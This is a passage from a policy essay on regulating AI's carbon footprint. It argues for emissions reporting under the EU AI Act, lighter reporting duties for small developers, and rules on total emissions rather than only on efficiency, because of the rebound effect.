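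Rules on AI models are harder to avoid by training abroad than rules on data centres. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that sells a model in the EU, wherever the provider trained it. If the Act also required providers to document the carbon intensity and location of training, that requirement would cover training abroad, which the data-centre label can't.

Reporting rules should be lighter for small developers, because fixed reporting costs are a greater burden on them. Requiring reports only above a size threshold would miss little of the total emissions, because the largest models account for so much of them. Below the threshold, repositories could fill in chip type, hours and location automatically from training logs, and developers could correct any errors. Manufacturers should supply the embodied emissions of their chips, because small developers cannot measure them.

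### Rules for efficiency or for total emissions?

The rebound effect is a stronger objection to labels and efficiency standards than to rules on total emissions, because labels and standards affect only the energy used per unit of work. Disclosure has the same weakness if it covers only energy per query, so developers should also report yearly totals. An emissions limit on power stations or a requirement for new clean generation still applies as AI use grows, because the duty grows with the electricity companies buy.
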